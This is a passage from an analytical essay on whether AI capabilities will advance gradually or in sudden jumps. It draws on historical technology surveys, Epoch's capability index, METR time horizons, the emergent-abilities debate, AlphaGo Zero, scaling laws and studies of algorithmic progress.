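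Sempere based his judgements mostly on Wikipedia articles, but they can be roughly checked against work by AI Impacts. A researcher there pointed out that the organisation had already investigated eight of his technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of those seven, all large and robust. If the same proportion held for all 12 of his big jumps, about five of the 50 technologies would qualify, or 10%. Seven cases are too few to show more than rough agreement.

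The AI Impacts researcher also thought that broad categories, such as robotics, might be more likely than narrow ones to contain a jump. Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in 24% of each. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* posted a similar list and objected that its rate of big jumps was well above the 5% people kept using in that discussion.

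For AI in particular, Sempere raised his estimate to 30%, though he said he had no principled way of making the adjustment. The right rate depends partly on how mature AI already is, because technologies tend to advance in larger steps when they are new. Early aeroplanes went from short hops to crossing oceans, while this year's airliner is only a little better than last year's. If developers can reach AGI by enlarging today's language models, AI is already fairly mature and the rate should be lower. If AGI needs a new method, as Byrnes expects, that method will still be near the start of its development and the rate should be higher.

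Many jumps that would matter in AI are also much smaller than the ones the surveys cover. Greenblatt counted a sudden advance worth two years of progress, but AI Impacts ignored anything below ten years. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret government project that spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI spending was then growing, the project would have been a little under four years ahead of the trend. It could have given one country an enormous lead, but AI Impacts would not have included it in its table. An estimate of around 10% is reasonable for a jump worth a century of progress, but neither survey gives a rate for jumps of a few years.

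Some people doubt that past technologies are a useful guide. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argued that almost any history looks smooth if you choose the measure and the period afterwards. Like Bensinger, he thought physics would have been a better guide to nuclear weapons than the history of explosives. Another commenter on Sempere's post suggested asking whether the people affected had time to react. For the Aztecs, large ships arrived suddenly, even though the ships may have improved gradually in Europe.

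*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, agrees that a trend line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two. It objects that the trend does not show what an AI at a given point on the line will be able to do. The objection is fair, but it is not evidence that AI will jump ahead of its trend.

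A jump in AI capabilities could take years to affect the economy. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until nearly everyone has one, from general-purpose technologies, which lead to many further innovations. If AI is a general-purpose technology, much of its economic effect will depend on other people finding uses for it and reorganising their businesses around it. AI that could do that work itself might shorten the delay.

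### Whether simple inventions cause jumps

One of AI Impacts' conditions for accepting the argument from one algorithm was that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The survey does not show whether they do. AI Impacts' general reply to the argument is that people have already invented many simple things, and since jumps are uncommon, most of those inventions cannot have caused one.

AI Impacts did not sort its cases by simplicity, and Grace left open whether jumps come more often from new insights than from further work along known lines. The ten largest cases include both. The superconductor depended on a surprising new kind of material and the George Washington Bridge depended on a new theory of how stiff a long bridge has to be, while the *Great Eastern* was mainly a very large ship.

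Grace also found it intuitive that a measure that depends on fewer parts should be more likely to jump. If so, the best fuel should improve more suddenly than the best engine, and the best engine more suddenly than the fastest car. But the eight trends closest to basic physics, which should depend on the fewest parts, had only one jump each on average. This is only slight evidence against the idea, because the trends also differed in other ways, including how much people cared about them. To test it properly, someone would have to rate a large sample of inventions for simplicity without knowing which had caused jumps, and then compare how often simpler and more complex inventions caused them.

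## Whether AI capabilities have risen steadily

The history of technology gives only a starting estimate, which AI's own record can change. One of AI Impacts' tests was whether AI had recently made a large jump on a measure people were already trying to improve. Two measures cover enough years to check for such a jump. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks an AI can complete, and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

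### How the two measures work

A single benchmark, or standard test, is informative only for a while. Early models score close to 0% and later ones close to 100%, and at either end the test can't show which of two models is better. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach the upper end within one to three years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking tests of different difficulty. It treats each model as having a single ability, *θ*, and each test as having a difficulty, *b*, and a steepness, *a*. The expected score is then

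score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. The index can compare an old model with the latest one, even if they have no test in common, as long as a model released between them shares a test with each.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch chose them so that Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change slightly.

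METR's measure uses a more natural unit, the time people need to complete a task. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time people needed, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

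The time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. It also doesn't succeed half the time on every task of that length. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

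### The record to September 2026

The table combines index values from Epoch AI with time horizons from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-6 Astra's index value comes from Epoch's September 2026 page on that model, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR.

| Model | Date | Index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
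| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | | at least 16 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in close to a straight line. Epoch fitted the line to the scores of record-setting models released up to June 2026. Extended to 3 September, the line gives 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and it scored 167, well inside the range. This result is better evidence of steady progress than a close fit to past scores, because Epoch did not use Astra's score to draw the line.

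The time horizon has grown exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction in March lowered some recent values. When Epoch launched its index, five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, a rise of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, which is broadly consistent with METR's figures.

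The latest time horizons are too uncertain to show whether there has been a jump. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it might have been no better than GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to set an upper limit. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical accident. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks could not measure a jump from 16 hours to 200.

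The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the tasks have become too easy only if the standard is 50% success. He is right that the time horizons are much shorter at 80%, which leaves more room to measure progress. But METR finds similar trends at both success rates, so the stricter standard gives no sign that progress has been less steady.

Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. If this made every horizon too long by the same factor, even ten, the line would still be straight and its doubling time would not change. Ramez Naam's criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are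 Wrong* is more damaging. He argues that the error is growing, because the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, at 80% success, rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. If he is right, progress on useful work has been slower than the chart implies, which is not a reason to expect a jump.

### The change of pace in 2024

Neither measure has followed a single straight line since 2023. Epoch AI compared a one-line fit with a fit of two connected lines, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The date is very uncertain, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Two lines were still clearly better than one after a penalty for the added complexity. Epoch had also found a speed-up of about 40%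 in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024.

Two connected lines describe a change of speed without a jump, and Christiano expects progress to speed up. Epoch's later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and tested how well each predicted the next six months. But on three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

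This pattern does include a step, and it fits Grace's observation that lasting changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide with jumps. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't rule out a gradual speed-up. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Its record before reasoning models covers only about a year, so Epoch might have missed a speed-up.

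### Sizing the largest step

OpenAI's release of o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024 produced the largest step in the index since GPT-4. It raised the record from 130.0, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84 days earlier, to 136.6. Measuring this step in years with AI Impacts' method requires choosing an earlier trend to compare it with.

The record had gone from 126.2 to 130.0 in the 1.27 years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.0 points a year. The size of the step is therefore

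6.64 ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 = 2.0 years

where 6.64 is the gain in points and 0.23 is the time since the last record, in years. Other trend lines give much smaller answers.

| Trend used | Points a year | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 0.8 years |
| Epoch's line before April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.6 years |
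| Epoch's line after April 2024 | 15.5 | 0.2 years |

The last row shows how a fitted trend line can make a step look smaller than it was. Epoch fitted the line to models released after April 2024, including o1-mini, so the step itself made the line steeper and looks small by comparison. AI Impacts avoids this by estimating the earlier trend only from data that precede the step.

The first row has the opposite problem because it starts with GPT-4, which was so far ahead when it appeared that rivals took almost a year to beat it, and then only by a fraction of a point. Starting there makes the trend look slow, because it includes the wait for others to catch up but leaves out the gain that put GPT-4 ahead. Epoch's line of about 8 points a year is probably fairer because it includes GPT-3.5 and other models from before GPT-4, but those older scores are very imprecise. In that longer record,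 GPT-3.5 scored 8.7 points above the previous best, a bigger step than o1-mini's, but the 90% range for its score is 18 points wide.

Even GPT-4's score is uncertain enough to change these estimates. If its true value was 120.8, the bottom of its 90% range, the earlier trend was 7.3 points a year and o1-mini's gain equaled about eight months of progress at that rate.

The step also looks larger if o1-mini and o1 count as one advance, since OpenAI released them within about three months of each other and both used the same new approach. In that case, the record rose 12.7 points in half a year. This is worth 3.7 years at the slowest rate in the table, or about one year at 8.3 points a year.

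This step is far below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum, and whether it reaches Greenblatt's threshold of two years' progress depends entirely on the trend line used. A gain of this size is less surprising on the fast-takeoff view than on the gradual one, but it is also consistent with Christiano's view. It did not give OpenAI a lasting lead, as DeepSeek, a Chinese company, passed o1-mini's score in January 2025 and Google passed o1's in March.

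### Steep rises on single tests

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve every game, but the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Over those roughly six months, the record on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points, close to its usual pace.

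OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% rather than 62.7%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. The ARC Prize Foundation obtained the 62.7% with a standard harness it uses to compare companies, and the 99.9% with one that included memory features designed by OpenAI. The gap between the March result and 99.9% would therefore reflect a change of harness as well as a change of model.

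ARC-AGI-3 scores had no earlier trend, so nobody can calculate how many years of progress their rise represents. The July score is more informative, because a model from another company had reached nearly half of Astra's score six weeks earlier. That model is the kind of slightly worse predecessor Christiano would expect.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had a similar history. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one remaining problem, and Epoch declared the test too easy to be useful. Epoch had meanwhile corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. If errors had made, say, 42% of the original problems impossible to get right, the early 5% would have been about 9% on the others, so the errors would explain very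 little of the rise.

The index formula shows how steady gains can produce such results. On an invented test with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.5, a model at 145 on the index should score about 8%, and one at 155 about 92%. At 14 points a year, the record index value rises that far in less than nine months. Two real models show part of such a rise. In one edition of the index, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8, with a score of 8% on the main FrontierMath test, and GPT-5 mini at 142.0, with a score of 19%.

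### Small errors and long tasks

Small improvements in accuracy at each step can greatly increase an AI's success on long tasks. If an AI gets each step right with probability *r* and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *rⁿ*. When *r* rises from 90% to 99%, the success rate on a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 60.5%.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
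|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 90% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

If errors fell by nine-tenths, perhaps over several years, someone who tried only the 50-step task would see the AI go from useless to fairly capable. The last column behaves much like METR's time horizon. Each tenfold cut in errors lets the AI manage tasks about ten times as long, so if errors fall at a constant percentage rate, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

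A mistake is less likely to ruin a real task, because the AI may notice and correct it. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially for this reason. An AI that can plan and correct its errors well enough to finish tasks that take weeks may also be able to finish tasks that take months. The horizon could then rise suddenly without an equally sudden gain in skill.

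### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and then did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller versions would not have predicted the improvement.

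Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the appearance of sudden gains. On a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases came from two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. For example, a model that got four digits of a five-digit sum right would score zero. When the researchers scored GPT-3's sums by how far each answer was from the correct one, larger versions improved smoothly. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

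Later work has shown that scoring does not fully explain sudden gains in ability. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and his colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction reached a certain quality, even under a scoring rule that gave partial credit. Schaeffer and others reported the same year that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer. Charlie Snell and his colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases they could use this to predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computing power would have the ability.

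So a sudden rise in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. A smooth curve is also of limited use if nobody knows where on it a new ability appears. People argued about this in the comments collected in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well programs predict text. Gwern Branwen answered that nobody had been able to tell from the trend when a model would become useful. Yudkowsky said that pointing to smooth curves is a "shell game" when the abilities people care about arrive in jumps.

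Christiano replied that he would happily predict gradual change in the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and asked Yudkowsky to propose something better if he disliked those measures. This is a reasonable challenge, because a view can't be proved wrong if its holders accept no measure in advance. But Yudkowsky's complaint is also fair when the measure is a benchmark, because a steady gain of 14 points a year does not show which year's gain will let an AI do something dangerous.

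### How a smooth index can hide a jump

A combined score can also hide a sudden jump in one ability. If an AI went from 0% to 100% on one of 20 tests and stayed the same on the others, its average score would rise by only five points. Epoch's index also combines results into one number, though not by simple averaging. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field. A breakthrough that at first affected only AI research, for example, might barely show up in the index.

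The tests limit how large a jump can appear. Test designers usually choose problems that current models fail but people can solve. If a new model got nearly everything right on every test, the index could show that it was better than the others but not how much better, until somebody wrote harder problems. This happened to METR's time horizon above 16 hours.

The results also depend on which tests go into an index. The three measures on which Epoch found a speed-up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch thinks this may be why it showed no speed-up. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares index points to IQ points, whose spacing depends on the statistical model behind them, so two gains of ten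 points need not be equal gains in ability. It also suggests that the 2024 speed-up could come from a flaw that Epoch's and METR's measurements share, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

Companies also keep some of their best models private. METR spent almost three months at Anthropic in 2026 with access to results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index, METR found the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the gain to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check the findings.

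Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the same record, once unreleased models are included, can't be explained as a single step at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. The public models alone could fit that explanation. If he is right, including the unreleased models makes Anthropic's progress look faster but less like a jump.

It is harder to say why Epoch's index has stayed near its line while Anthropic's shows a large speed-up. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other practical computer work, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Anthropic's index also follows a single company, whereas Epoch's follows whichever company is ahead. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best public model rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by 22 points a year from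 then until June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. In September 2025 Anthropic was about three points behind OpenAI, and by June it held the record. Some of its speed-up was therefore catching up, which can happen without any change in the pace of the leading models.

### The olympiad forecast

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano found one question on which they disagreed enough to record their odds: whether, by 2025, an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) puts his probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%.

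In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental AI had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Neither AI solved the last problem, which was the hardest. Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest up to 2025.

If Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability to an AI winning gold and Christiano gave 8%, the win would have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of Yudkowsky's view, if the forecasts are applied directly to the two views. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 84 to 92, or about 0.9.

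But the forecasts were about how soon AI would get good at mathematics, and neither man derived his number from his view of takeoff. Both thought the result unlikely, so it mainly showed that progress was faster than they expected. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also says both men expect fairly steady progress for now, so their predictions look alike until a takeoff begins. The likelihood ratio between the two views should therefore be much closer to 1 than to 2.

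If anything, AI reached gold the way Christiano would expect. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. After that, a gold medal in 2025 was no longer very surprising on either view. Two companies announced the same gold-medal score within days of each other that year, so neither had pulled far ahead.

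## Whether AI has grown more complicated as it has grown more capable

AI could progress steadily because developers keep adding parts to their designs, as Hanson expects, or because they run much the same design with more computing power and data. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2017, when DeepMind simplified its Go program and the program improved.

### AlphaGo Zero

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had several parts. One neural network suggested moves and another estimated who was winning. A search procedure used both to look ahead and played games out quickly to the end. The program's designers first trained it on games between human experts, and they gave it hand-made descriptions of the board.

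DeepMind removed most of this from its successor, AlphaGo Zero. A single network suggested moves and judged positions. Its only input was the stones on the board, it learned only by playing against itself, and its search no longer played games out to the end. After three days of training, it beat the Lee Sedol version by 100 games to 0. Scientific American reports that AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised AI chips, compared with 48 for the earlier version. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance without any human input.

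In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture, but DeepMind discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and the program improved. Hanson had also expected AI projects to rely on components from many companies, but one laboratory did very well with a few fairly general ideas.

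Yudkowsky was also impressed by how fast Go programs improved. Within about two years, they went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any self-improvement. He admitted that he hadn't predicted this and had lost money betting against such rapid progress, because reality was more extreme than his own position. The lost bet doesn't necessarily refute his argument, since a result that surprises both sides still favours whichever side gave it the higher probability. But it does show that his theory had not enabled him to predict how fast progress would be.

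A simpler design did not necessarily need less computing power. AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, used 5,000 chips just to generate its training games. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, a leading chess program, when it beat it. By his very rough calculation, Stockfish might have improved by about as much with that hardware.

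Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected broadly capable AI to do the same. He therefore considered one strong program built around a single tool weak evidence. He suggested looking at how complicated the strongest and broadest systems are, even if they are far below human level.

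A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view named two findings that would move him towards Yudkowsky's: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. Yet Hanson has treated steady improvement without much new architecture as evidence for gradual progress. It helps to know whether such a record exists before deciding which view it would support.

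### From the transformer to current models

Language models are a better test than Go programs because they can do many things. Nearly all of them use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It is a stack of layers that all share the same basic design. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gathers relevant information from elsewhere in the text, and a small neural network then processes the result. During the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more probable.

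GPT-2 had all of this in 2019, and the open models released since still have it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Kokotajlo said that GPT-2 and GPT-3, like AlphaGo Zero, beat many specialised programs with a very simple design and a lot of computing power. GPT-3 was substantially better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger.

Developers have nevertheless added a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists the main additions, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives measurements or collected estimates of how much computing power some of them save.

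| Addition | What it does | Estimated saving in training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the parts within each layer | Help the model learn faster or more reliably | Mostly less than 2-fold each |
| Expert routing, or "mixture of experts" | Divides part of a layer into many small networks and uses only a few for each token | 2- to 3-fold |
| Cheaper forms of attention | Let the model handle long documents without running out of memory | Unclear |
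| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Rewards answers that people prefer | Mainly changes behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | Rewards correct results, which teaches the model to reason at length | About 10-fold for reasoning models, but they cost more to run |
| Tools and harnesses | Let the model search, run programs and keep notes | Outside these estimates |

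Whether this makes AI much more complicated depends on the measure, and none is standard. Measured by length of code, the model itself has become only slightly more complicated. Karpathy's program for defining and training GPT-2 has about 600 lines, and most of the changes within a layer would add only a few more. Expert routing may add hundreds of small networks, but they share one design, so a programmer can write it once and set the number of copies.

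Another measure is the number of training stages. GPT-2 had one, pretraining, while current models also go through several kinds of reinforcement learning, for which developers have to build thousands of problems and practice environments. The complete product has become even more complicated. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, which shows how much the harness can matter. A harness is the kind of special-purpose software that Hanson expected.

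The biggest recent step in capability seems to have come from training, with little change to the architecture. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that all the gains over 18 months came from later training. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is true, one addition to the training process was enough to produce the reasoning models, though making it effective took a great deal of detailed work.

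### How error falls with scale

Researchers can predict fairly well how much a transformer will improve if they make it larger or train it on more text. The formula they use is called a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, a measure of the model's average error when it predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from having too little data. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. Researchers find *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to experiments. *A* and *B* set how large the second and third terms are, and *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

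In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind published one such fit, with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. Other data would give different values. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a developer can also use the formula to estimate the loss achievable with a given amount of computing.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss | Loss above *E* |
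|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 0.30 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.12 |

The first two models took similar amounts of computing to train, but the smaller one does better because it trained on nearly five times as much text. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had led developers to put too much of their computing into larger models. Hoffmann and his colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and data at the same rate. People call this correction "Chinchilla", after the DeepMind model in the second row.

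The third model uses 100 times as much computing as the second, and its avoidable error is half as large. The formula has no sudden jumps, so steadily increasing the size of the same design should steadily improve prediction, although particular abilities may still appear abruptly.

A new design changes the constants. If it reduces *A* and *B*, it saves a similar proportion of computing at every scale, but if it increases *a* or *b*, its advantage grows as developers use more computing. In the second case, a single invention can keep producing gains for years that someone measuring progress might mistake for a series of new inventions.

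### Dividing the credit

That mistake may explain a puzzle about how fast AI's algorithms have improved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient, even though the two designs are not very different.

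Gundlach and colleagues investigated an earlier estimate, by Anson Ho and others, that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. For each change, they measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components had reduced the computing needed by less than half.

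The savings also overlapped. If they had been independent, multiplying them together would have given a total gain of 21.7-fold over an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the transformer. The researchers found a gain of 7.9-fold. Adding up a long list of small published improvements can therefore overstate the total, because some of them may solve the same problem.

They then trained modern transformers, transformers without four later improvements, and LSTMs at a range of sizes. Removing the later improvements hardly changed how fast error fell with scale. The LSTM's error fell more slowly than the transformer's, so the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extended these trends to the amount of computing developers used in 2023 and estimated the total gain at 3,360-fold.

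| Source of the gain | Size | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Change from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other improvements they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. Two changes account for 88% of the progress on this scale, which is lumpier than Hanson would expect. But much of the transformer's 352-fold advantage appeared only as developers scaled it up. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of computing, and earlier estimates were between 20- and 60-fold. Computing budgets for notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a gain of 20- to 77-fold equalled two to three years of that growth. This would meet Greenblatt's standard for a sudden advance, but not AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

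It also comes close to the 100-fold improvement from architecture that Hanson said could put one team far ahead, but only in computing saved. In Hoffmann's formula, 77 times as much computing would cut avoidable error by about half, which is useful but far from a 77-fold improvement in what the model can do. Google's researchers also published the design, so other developers could use it. The comparison exaggerates the jump, because a basic LSTM was not the best language model anyone could have built in 2017.

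The 2023 estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the researchers extended their results by about five orders of magnitude. But when they made the difference between the slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTM, and that they didn't test better data or anything introduced after 2023.

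Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly tested how much training data contributes. They took a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on every combination of design and text, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Better text reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so the new text helped old designs too.

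In Hanson's terms, this is largely an improvement in content. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the 2025 collection drew on far more of the internet and used a trained program to pick out the most useful pages. But Patel and Han warn that larger models may depend less on careful selection. They also think new designs mattered mainly because they made it possible to use more computing, by keeping training stable and preventing the chips from running out of memory. Measuring how much computing a design saves does not capture this benefit.

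Computing power has grown much more than either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a general-knowledge and reasoning test, and estimates how each model's score depended on its computing power, release date and developer. Over that period, improvements shared by the whole field made models 7.5 times as efficient, while the computing power behind the best model grew almost 5,000-fold.

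Mertens and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in computing multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that got 20% right would reach about 33% with the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, and about 82% with the 5,000-fold increase in computing. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to scale. Individual companies' secret methods made a big difference to small models but little to the best ones, which counts against the idea that a clever team with few computers could easily take the lead.

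This result may already be out of date. The data end just as reasoning models were spreading, and the researchers calculated computing power from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have since improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

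Byrnes broke down the savings in a much smaller example, Karpathy's program nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. These are guesses, chosen to match the total, but they fit the larger studies' finding that design is only one part of the improvement.

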